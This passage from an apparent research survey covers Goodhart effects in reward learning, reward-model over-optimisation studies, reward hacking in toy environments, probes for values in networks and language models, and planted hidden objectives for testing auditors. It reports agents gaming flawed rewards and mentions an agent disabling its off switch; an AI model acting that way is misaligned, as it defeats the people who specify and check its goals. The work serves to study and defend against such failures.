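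Dependence between the goal and the error can also make the result worse than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, the goal can still rise without limit, although its correlation with the measure falls to zero among the highest scores. In another case, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the error is heavy-tailed in a way that depends on the goal. The expected goal then falls to 0, its lowest possible value, while a random choice has a positive value on average.

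### Gradient descent and random search

Choosing the best of 1,000 random options is one way to search, but most training uses gradients, which show how to change an option to raise its score fastest. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of AI agents, asked how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law. He asked whether an option found by following gradients tends to have a lower true value than a randomly sampled option with the same learned score.

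A small experiment tested this using neural networks for both the true and the learned utility. Each network had ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten neurons. The experimenters first trained the true network on 1,023 random points, because untrained networks were so smooth and alike that they were too easy to learn. They then trained the other network to match the true one at only 50 random points. They sampled a million points, moved each one 50 steps along the gradient of the learned utility, and then compared points whose learned scores were within about 0.01 of each other.

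Over ten repetitions, the points found by gradients had fairly consistently lower true utility than random points with the same learned score. Points picked as the best of 100 random points showed no such gap, as expected, because that method chooses only by the score. In the toy model with V and X, the expected true value depends only on the learned score, so the model can't represent this effect.

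The programmers then trained the learned network to match the true network's *gradients* at the sampled points instead of its values. This reversed the result, and points found by following gradients now did better than random ones with the same score. An error may therefore do less harm if it doesn't affect the directions in which the search moves. However, the comparison was unequal because the second network learned from 500 numbers instead of 50, as each gradient contained ten numbers, one per input. People also don't provide gradients when they compare two options. Another person tried a similar experiment with random polynomials and could not draw any useful conclusions.

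Errors too small to change which option scores highest can also harm gradient training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a learned reward that ranks the best answer first but scores a bad answer above the model's current average. Training can stall near the bad answer, which slows the improvement in true reward.

### A trained reward model in place of the person

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure over-optimisation in language models, but collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive. They used a trained reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without noise. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked how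 the gold model scored the results.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. The gold score R followed a different curve for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

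In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the decline that follows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Sampling more answers would lower the score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much stronger evidence for it than fitting data they had already seen.

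Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score for any given KL.

The model with normal, independent errors cannot by itself explain the falling curves, since it predicts that true value always rises with the learned score. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. Something similar happened with the spoon in the feeding task. The same explanation would reconcile their curves with the light tails that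 Kwa and colleagues measured, because the errors would then depend on the true value.

Several later studies found the same pattern with other stand-ins. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgements were the gold standard.

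One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds would add βd·log k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

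### Ensembles and noisy labels

Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, but human annotators often disagree on 25% or more of comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and flipped 25% of the labels in one version. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion.

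They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways. One was to take the average. Another was to take the lowest of the five, so that an answer would score well only if every model liked it. The third was to take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models:

score = mean of the five scores − λ × their variance

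With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement each prevented over-optimisation, with or without flipped labels. Averaging failed to prevent it when 25% of the labels were flipped. For reward models with 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

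The ensemble works because random errors in training lead the five models to overrate different answers. But all five learn from the same data, so if a teacher always preferred the worse drive at night, as in the earlier example, they would all learn this preference. They would then agree with one another, and neither cautious method would lower the score. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their results provide no evidence about consistent errors like this one.

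### Newer results with larger stand-ins

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, and they derive it from a toy model much like the one with 1,000 options. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. The method has M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the original model. They prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

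σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit, so extra optimisation stops helping once the comparisons have run out of information. The limit also holds with Boltzmann noise in the labels.

Under this rule, the benefit of more data grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the highest gold score each reward model reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model and clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

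These results rule out rapid growth but don't confirm the square root. A curve based on log M alone explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than the square root when the smallest model learned from noisy labels. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models with clean labels. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find the best number of answers to sample. A developer with human raters would need many more ratings to find that number. The paper lists tests with human preferences, and with actual training of the language model, as future work.

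In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) examined whether better predictions lead to better training. Their reward models are language models that pick the better of two stories. Some answer at once, while others write out their reasoning first. The gold standard was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on story pairs from Reddit. Its choices matched the Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs.

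The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges trained other language models to write stories, the models trained by the direct judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, for example, the writer trained by the direct judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. (Elo ratings, as in chess, are calculated from the results of pairwise contests.) The writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 of a writer trained by an ordinary reasoning model with no training as a judge. Such a model agreed with the gold judge only 60% of the time, compared with 83% for the trained reasoning judge.

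This repeats Tien and colleagues' finding with much larger models, but it doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the direct judges by imitating correct answers, so the training method could also explain the difference. The gold judge was also a direct judge that had learned by imitation, so it may share some of the direct judges' errors and overrate the stories they encouraged. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, but the result was inconclusive.

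All the studies that use a trained "gold" model in place of human preferences have a version of this problem, because the gold model's own errors count as correct. If the gold model prefers long answers and the learned model copies this preference, the copying improves the learned model's score. A gold model is still a harder test than a short list of planted weights, because it is more complicated and its preferences come partly from human data. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up does not capture the gap between the labels and what people actually want, and warn that similarities between reward models might make the results misleading for human preferences.

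### Screening new experience with the learned function

In these studies, training exploits the learned function's errors. An agent might also use what it has already learned to guard against a faulty reward signal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests this idea with an agent that first learns from safe experience. When a later experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores the predicted behaviour using the learned function as it was before the experience. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

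In Box Moving, one of the test environments, the agent can only move up or down, and stepping on an arrow moves a box in that direction. The agent first learns in a safe version, where the goal is to move the box up. The full version adds a cell that wrongly gives 5 points when pressed, and the highest reward comes from pressing it repeatedly while pushing the box down. An ordinary agent learns to do this. With the new method, the agent's existing function gives a low score to a future where the box moves down, so the agent rejects the experience that would lead to it.

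In all seven environments, with ten runs each, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward. But these environments are very simple. Four are small grids, and the other three are standard simulated robots with one artificial bonus added to each. In Reacher, for example, the arm gets 50 extra points for staying in one small region for 15 frames. Such a bonus is easy to detect because it differs sharply from the reward the agent predicts.

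The method also needs examples of safe behaviour. For the grids, Opryshko and colleagues built a version of each environment without the fault, which requires knowing what the fault is. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the bonus. In another grid, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of which tomatoes were really watered.

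Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the learned function's estimate is always within ε of the true reward for the two copies, accepting an experience can lower the true reward by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. This bound covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over thousands of accepted experiences. It also requires the function to be accurate about behaviour that the agent hasn't tried yet. The learned reward in the feeding task was inaccurate about such behaviour. It gave a higher score to moving the spoon behind the patient's head, so a check based on that function would have accepted the experiences that led to that behaviour.

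## Trained networks as test subjects

In the feeding task, the robot learned during training to send the spoon behind the patient's head, though nobody had written a rule telling it to. Most of the simulated agents in earlier tests could not surprise researchers in this way, because the researchers had specified both the agents' values and their mistakes. A trained network has flaws of its own, which makes it a more realistic test subject, but it is less certain what the network values. Researchers know which reward they used in training, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

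### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that move through small mazes. An agent gains 1 for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach one. If the goal in training is always a red cross, the agent could learn to seek red crosses, anything red, or any cross, and would earn the same reward in each case.

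The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. Training copies of these agents on a second goal gave 96 more. They put all 108 agents in 276 new kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

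The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score, assumed that the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time. Their training didn't require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two objects. The result somewhat supports using Boltzmann agents in simulations. But the measure counts only which object the agent chose more often, so it doesn't show whether the error rates follow the Boltzmann rule.

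Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of the training process. In a simplified version, an object is worth the sum of its colour and its shape, and training raises both by equal amounts until the goal is worth 4:

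| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the third row, crosses are already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so the black cross needs only 2 more, which the colour and the shape share. The resulting agent prefers a red ring to a black ring, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching something black. The full model also allows for similarities between features and for agents that reach neither object. Brown and Young fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents, and report that it also predicts the effects of kinds of training it was not fitted to.

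Suppose a researcher tests a value-learning method on the agent in the third row and treats the most recent reward as the correct answer. The method would score lower for reporting that the agent likes red, although the report is accurate. None of the training rewards depended on rings either, so for that choice the researcher can compare the estimate only with the agent's behaviour, not with a planted value.

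### A reward function that learned the score bar

A learned reward function can pick up the wrong feature in the same way. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the sorting robot, now calls this the problem of *value generalisation*. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) divides the problem into three parts. An AI system has to recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters for its values, work out which features should guide its decision, and then make the decision and try to improve on it.

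A small video game illustrates the problem. People enter from the left of the screen and have to escape on the right. The player can make a person drill through an obstacle or blow the person up, which also kills anyone nearby. A yellow bar grows with every rescue, and a big yellow frowning face covers the bar after every explosion.

A network trained to recognise rescues in recordings of a human player did so almost perfectly on recordings outside its training set, mostly by detecting growth in the yellow bar. It scored the yellow face as an enormous success, so an agent trained on the learned reward blew up everyone it could.

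The agent then looked for its own mistake by using a classifier to compare the frames that scored highly during its play with the rescues in the human recordings. The classifier could tell them apart almost immediately, sooner than it could tell one set of levels from another. This suggested an error but didn't prove one, because a very good new strategy would also look unfamiliar. The agent next learned a second reward function, with the suspicious frames added as examples of *low* reward. Training on this function led it to drill constantly, which is close to the best strategy. Always using the lower of the two rewards also worked well, but averaging them gave unstable results.

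However, someone who repeated the experiment found that the correction had fixed the agent's behaviour, but the function still rewarded the bar's growth instead of the rescue. When the bar grew without a rescue, the original function gave a score of 0.58 and the corrected one 0.60. When a person escaped but the bar stayed still, both gave a score near 0. This is probably because the agent never saw a rescue without the bar growing, so the new examples could teach it to avoid explosions but not to recognise a rescue. Adding edited frames in which people escaped and the bar did not move helped with both errors, and as few as 40 had an effect.

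The first correction loses almost no reward in the game, but it would fail if a designer removed the bar. Editing the frames is a better repair, but it requires someone who already knows that the rescue matters and the bar doesn't. It also makes the test easier, because the difficult cases become part of the training. Armstrong gives the example of a network that mistakes snow for a sign of wolves because every wolf in its training pictures stood on snow. The network would pass the test only because it had been trained on enough pictures of wolves elsewhere.

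### Looking for values inside a Pong player

Researchers who can't trust the training reward might look for the agent's values inside the network. They usually train a *probe*, a simple function that estimates some quantity from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, using agents that play Pong. Each agent has a value network, which estimates the state value, or how well the game is going, and a policy network, which chooses the moves. They suspected that the policy network also needs some internal estimate of value to choose well.

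They wanted to find this estimate without giving the probe the true values. Their method, adapted from *Contrast Consistent Search*, uses the fact that one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player should be worth −0.6 to the other. The training feeds the network each position from both sides and adjusts the probe until its two scores cancel. An extra term pushes the scores away from zero, because the scores would also cancel if the probe gave every position a 0.

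This worked in the late layers of the value network, where it was least needed because that network already outputs its estimate. In the policy network, the probe instead detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features also switch sign when the players swap places, so they meet the condition as well as the true value does. Dumas and colleagues found that changing the weight of the extra term made little difference.

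A second kind of probe, which Dumas and colleagues trained to reproduce the value network's outputs, did find the value in the policy network. Its success means the activations contain enough information to calculate the value, but the policy network might never use that information to choose a move. The researchers didn't calculate how accurate either probe was. The agent was also a poor test subject, because it rated most positions as about even until the ball had gone past a player.

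In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers outlined another way to train the probe, using the rule that a position's value should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next position. A commenter felt that using the true reward was "cheating". The true reward records what happened in the game, which may not be what the agent expected. For example, an agent might be confident about a shot because it misjudges how the ball bounces. A probe trained on the real results would give that position a low value, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent had expected to lose the point.

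The commenter added that it may be impossible to model what a system wants without also modelling what it believes. Lang and Forré reached a similar conclusion about human evaluators. The outline also included a method that needs no rewards. It adds noise to the policy and requires the probe to rate the original above the noisy versions. This assumes that the noise makes the agent play worse by its own standards.

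### An agent that tracks someone else's preferences

An agent's activations may also contain information about the wishes of the people around it. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested this in a small world where an agent presses a button to collect apples. When the agent has taken too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The agent can scare the human away with an electric fence, but running the fence lowers its reward, so the best strategy is to switch it on just before the human gets angry.

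Wichers trained a small network to judge from the agent's activations whether the human was content, using only 50 labelled examples. The scores below are the probability that the judge rates a random example of a content human above a random example of a discontented one, so guessing scores 0.5:

| What the judge was given | Score |
|---|---|
| Activations of the agent | 0.93 |
| The single most informative activation | 0.88 |
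| The picture of the world | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| A compressed version of the picture | 0.60 |

The fourth row is the most useful comparison because that agent learned to collect apples in the same kind of world but had no reason to track the human's mood. Its activations were no more helpful than the picture, so the advantage in the first row probably comes from that row's agent having to predict the human's anger.

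This also limits what the method could find. An agent learns about preferences that affect its own reward, and the simulated human can take apples back. If the human were unhappy but unable to do anything about it, the activations would probably reveal as little as those in the fourth row. The agent also doesn't share the human's preferences, and uses what it knows about them to protect its apples. Armstrong likewise distinguishes between an AI system that knows what people would consider best and one that does it.

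Wichers and three others continued the work in *Extraction of human preferences* (2021). As before, in the apple world, fine-tuning the agent's own network to judge the human's preference did better than training on pictures. It did no better in the shooting game Doom, where the "preference" was which of two characters a monster was attacking. The team stopped the project after this result.

One team member later said that they had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition, aiming for ones that were neither too easy nor too hard to predict. If a preference is obvious from the picture, the activations can't add much, and if it is too subtle, the agent won't have learned it. The method's success therefore depends partly on which preferences the researchers chose for the test.

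### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Language models are much closer to the naturally inconsistent agent that Armstrong could not find in 2019. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact.

They gave every outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

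P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the means of two outcomes are 1 apart, a model chooses the better one 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% of the time when both are 2. This resembles jitter, except that the amount of noise can differ from one outcome to another and the researchers estimate it instead of choosing it.

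We can't tell from the standard deviation whether a model's answers vary because it is unsure or because small changes in the question sway it. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels any general tendency to pick the first option. But a model that always picked the first option would then look the same as one that was indifferent between all the options.

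The larger models had clearer preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted some open-ended answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

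Some of the models' choices would mislead a standard value-learning method. Mazeika and colleagues offered the models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting and didn't fit exponential discounting well, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with capability. A method that assumed a fixed discount rate would therefore get these models wrong in the same way as the earlier hyperbolic agent. (Models without a consistent pattern were left out of this analysis.)

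The fitted utilities may also mix means with ends. In another test, a model compared situations that could lead to a good or a bad result. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a situation that leads to the good result 70% of the time has a state value of 0.7. The utilities of larger models matched these state values more closely. A model that gives a high utility to receiving $500,000 may therefore value the money only for what it could buy. Anyone who used these utilities as a reward function would risk the error that Marklund and colleagues describe.

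### How much the wording matters

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate *exchange rates*. For each good, they fitted a curve in which the utility of N units is

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

They concluded from such curves that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. As with the man and his alarm, the data can't show whether the choices or the denial is the mistake.

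The exact rate is also sensitive to small differences in utility. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a = 0.2, for example, a difference of 0.46 produces a rate of 10 to 1, and an error of 0.14 in that difference would double or halve the rate.

To check for such errors, Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and option labels, and after long stretches of unrelated code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions, which is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on wording. But obvious cases raise the correlation, since almost any sensible ranking puts an asteroid impact far below a kayak.

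Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each wording shifts each outcome's utility by a separate random amount with a standard deviation of 0.33. The utilities from two wordings would still have a correlation of 0.9. But about a third of wordings would reverse the order of two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.2.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are much more sceptical about a related use of survey questions, measuring how closely a model's answers match those of a particular culture. They test three assumptions behind this practice: that the match is a property of the model and not of the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They conclude that current surveys have significant limitations and that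 researchers should systematically check how robust their results are.

The two papers don't necessarily conflict. Mazeika and colleagues mostly rank very different outcomes, whereas the differences between cultures on a survey question may be small, so a change of wording can more easily hide or reverse them. The exchange rates are probably more like the survey differences. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so a model that valued all lives equally could not indicate a tie. If it habitually broke such ties in some way, for instance by picking the country that appeared less often in its training data, the habit would look like a value in the fitted curves.

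Armstrong decided which differences between his robot's answers were noise, but nobody has done so for a language model. Consistent answers are evidence that a utility function can summarise the model's choices, but a model that consistently imitates what some kind of person would say would also give consistent answers.

### Preferences in a model's activations

Researchers can also use a probe to study the same preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an experiment in which Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, saw two tasks at a time and had to pick one and do it. Its choices among 10,000 tasks gave a utility for each task, and the utilities from separate runs had a correlation of 0.94. The model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction, and avoided harmful requests.

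The researchers then trained a probe to estimate a task's utility from the activations produced when the model read that task alone. The obvious worry is that such a probe only recognises topics. It could learn that a task is about mathematics, and that the model tends to choose mathematics, without finding anything that represents a preference. They therefore tested it on topics left out of its training and on preferences that they had changed with instructions:

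| Test | Correlation between probe and fitted utilities |
|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.86 |
| Topics left out of training | 0.82 |
| New tastes stated in the instructions | 0.63 |
| Model plays a practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| Model plays a devotee of beauty | 0.73 |
| Model plays a villain | 0.38 |
| Model plays a sadist | −0.16 |

A probe that used only a numerical summary of the task's text reached 0.35 on the left-out topics, so the topic can't explain most of the result. The result in the third row is stronger than it looks, because the utilities under the new instructions correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones. In a finer test, the model received a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence mentioned an interest. The probe ranked the task that matched this interest first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases and second in the other four.

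Researchers can use these instructions to plant values in a trained network. A researcher who tells the model that it hates cheese knows which way its preferences should move, and can check that its choices do move that way before testing the probe.

The sadist is the hardest case because its instructions reverse the model's usual preferences, so the model likes harmful requests best. The probe might have learned something like how well a task suits a helpful assistant, which would match the model's preferences until the model played a very different character. A probe trained on the villain did much better with the sadist, at 0.68. Training on a mixture of characters also helped, even with the same total number of tasks. Testing only the Midwesterner and the devotee of beauty would have given a researcher no reason to expect the failure.

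A probe also reached 0.63 with activations from the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant. This result is harder to interpret because that version only continues text, so it is unclear whether it has preferences at all. The report suggests that this version may represent the values of whatever character it is writing, or that the probe may rely on complex descriptions of the tasks that later training turns into preferences.

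The researchers tested whether the model uses what the probe finds by *steering* it, which means changing its activations directly. They added the probe's direction while the model read one task and subtracted it while the model read the other. On 300 pairs where the model's choice already varied, this changed the probability of choosing the first task by about 17%, while random directions had almost no effect on average. The direction therefore has some influence on choices, but the researchers call this evidence weak. Most of what determines the model's choice must lie elsewhere, or in a form that this kind of steering doesn't affect.

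### A signal of success

An internal signal that looks like a preference can turn out to be something else. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for an estimate of how likely it is to achieve its current goal. They used 300 written conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph written after the assistant works out the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the text satisfies the rule from the average activations afterward. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

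The direction also worked for rules not used to find it. When Qwen solved competition mathematics problems, its activations lay further along this direction if it later said its answer was correct, and they moved back just before it changed its mind with a word such as "Wait". Steering towards high values made the model more confident and less likely to reconsider, and steering towards low values did the opposite.

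In the first section's terms, the axis resembles a state-value function more than a reward function, because it reflects how well things are going rather than what the model wants. Jiang and colleagues tested this distinction by raising the value of one option in a list while the model was reading it, but the model didn't choose that option more often. A researcher would therefore be wrong to take "value" here to mean what the model wants.

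### Planting a preference by training

Jiang and colleagues also ran something close to a recovery test. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick a certain word from any list that contained it, so the correct answer was known for each copy. The axis gave that word the highest score in 21% of trials before this training, which is close to chance, and in 36% afterwards. This would be a poor way to discover the planted word, and asking the model to choose from a few lists would probably be far more reliable.

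Researchers can plant broader preferences too. Mazeika and colleagues had language models play American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, and collected their votes on pairs of outcomes. If 7 out of 10 simulated citizens preferred one outcome, the researchers trained a model to choose it 70% of the time. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios. The trained network has a known target for each pair in its training, although that target is only a language model's prediction of how citizens would vote.

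Researchers could also use a planted objective to test *auditors*, people or programs that examine a model for goals its developers may not know about. The researchers would train a model to pursue the objective, keep the objective secret, and see whether the auditors discover it. This is a harder test than recovering weights from a simulated driver, because the objective is mixed in with everything else the network has learned.

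But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed naturally. In the experiment with words, training raised the preferred word's score on the value axis about 25 times as much as it raised the scores of control words, even in ordinary sentences. The training also affected unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Models trained to *avoid* a word did the opposite when they had to use it.

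An auditor with copies of the model from before and after the training could look for whatever changed most, without any theory of what a preference is. That would not work for Gemma's liking for mathematics, which may have formed gradually during training on a huge variety of text. An auditor who finds every planted objective could still miss preferences of that kind.

One answer to this objection is to make the planted objective less conspicuous. Researchers could train it in early, follow it with a lot of other training, and give the auditors only the final model. The maze experiments suggest that the objective might survive, since agents still valued features of their first goal after 3 million steps of training on another. But later training can also change the objective without removing it. In the simplified model of the maze agents, crosses were worth 2 after the first stage and 3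 after the second, although nobody had set out to change their value. This approach would therefore give researchers a more natural test subject, but they would be less sure what the auditors should find.

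## What a realistic validation would require

Researchers disagree about whether a more natural test subject is worth a less certain answer, and about how much anyone can learn from a toy model.

### The dispute over toy experiments

People who defend toy models argue that a method's success with a large language model is weak evidence for the idea behind it, because the method may have succeeded for many other reasons, such as a lucky prompt or better data. In a toy model, researchers know the correct answer, can change one thing at a time, and can run thousands of trials for very little money. On this view, a good study demonstrates an idea in a small model, then checks that the effect appears in real data.

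Other researchers would rather practise on something as close as possible to the real problem. Some solutions may depend on details of how large models behave that a toy model leaves out.

A more specific objection is that some gridworlds are so simple that running them adds almost nothing to knowing their rules. If an agent can disable its own off switch and earns more reward by doing so, anyone who hears the rules can work out what it will do. One critic of such worlds proposed, as a minimum standard for a richer one, that a method that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational should fail quickly in it. Otherwise, the world is too simple for researchers to learn anything from it about better models of people. Better graphics wouldn't be enough, because a three-dimensional game may still show the score on the screen, where an agent can read it.

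Many of the tests described so far would probably not meet this standard. In Shah and colleagues' grids, networks that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator still earned about 80% of the maximum reward on average. The standard seems right for toy models meant to show that a method works, but it is too strict for counterexamples such as Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, which is useful because anyone can check it by hand.

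### Testing a procedure or testing its product

Suppose a team trains an assistant in a simulated town and finds that it helps the simulated residents. If the team releases that assistant, it assumes that an assistant that learned to help simulated residents will also help real ones. If the team instead uses the same procedure to train a new assistant with real people, it assumes only that the procedure will work with them too. This assumption is weaker, but it could still be false, since a procedure that works in every simulated town might not work in real ones.

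A theory of why the procedure works would help. A programmer who steps through a sorting algorithm on a list of five numbers can see why it will sort a list of any length, and so learn much more than someone who only checks that a few short lists came out in order.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation that correctly identified a good training procedure but did not produce a better model. People preferred the initial small language model's answers to a reference model's 44% of the time. This figure was 43% after reinforcement learning on simulated ratings and 55% after the same procedure on human ratings.

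### What the test should include

The failures in the earlier sections suggest seven requirements:

| Requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The agent is a person or a trained network | The method copes only with flaws that a programmer thought of |
| Something other than the method's assumptions fixes the correct answer | The simulator and the method share a mistake, so the score can't reveal it (the inverse crime) |
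| One team plants the values and another infers them | Researchers who know the answer adjust the method until its output looks right |
| The agent's errors match measurements of real choosers | The method averages out random errors but fails on systematic ones |
| Some situations are unlike the training data | The method learns a feature that usually accompanies the value, such as the yellow score bar |
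| Something optimises the learned function | Good average accuracy hides a few outcomes that the function badly overrates |
| The simulation ranks methods as real data do | Researchers choose the method that suits the simulator |

Some of these requirements conflict. For example, a person is the most realistic agent, but a person's values are the hardest to fix in advance. None of the studies below meets all seven.

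### Do simulated ratings pick the right method?

A simulation can be useful even if it gives every method the wrong score, as long as it ranks the methods correctly. Dubois and colleagues designed their simulator to do this. They made 13 simulated raters by giving different prompts to several language models, and reversed 25% of the ratings at random. A thousand simulated ratings cost $6, compared with $300 for human ratings.

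They then ran the main methods twice, once with simulated ratings and simulated judges and once with human ratings and human judges. The scores show how often the judges preferred a model's answers to those of the reference model:

| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers by the learned reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
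| Training the model on its own best answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the two methods that imitate example answers. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.94 for these six methods. It rises to 0.98 when existing models such as GPT-4 are included, but some of those are so much better or worse than the rest that almost any judge would rank them correctly.

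The two methods that swapped ranks don't use ratings, which leaves four that learn from comparisons. Those four rank in the same order in both columns, which is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in 24. Before the human test, Dubois and colleagues also dropped two methods for doing badly in the simulation, so nobody checked whether the simulation was wrong about them.

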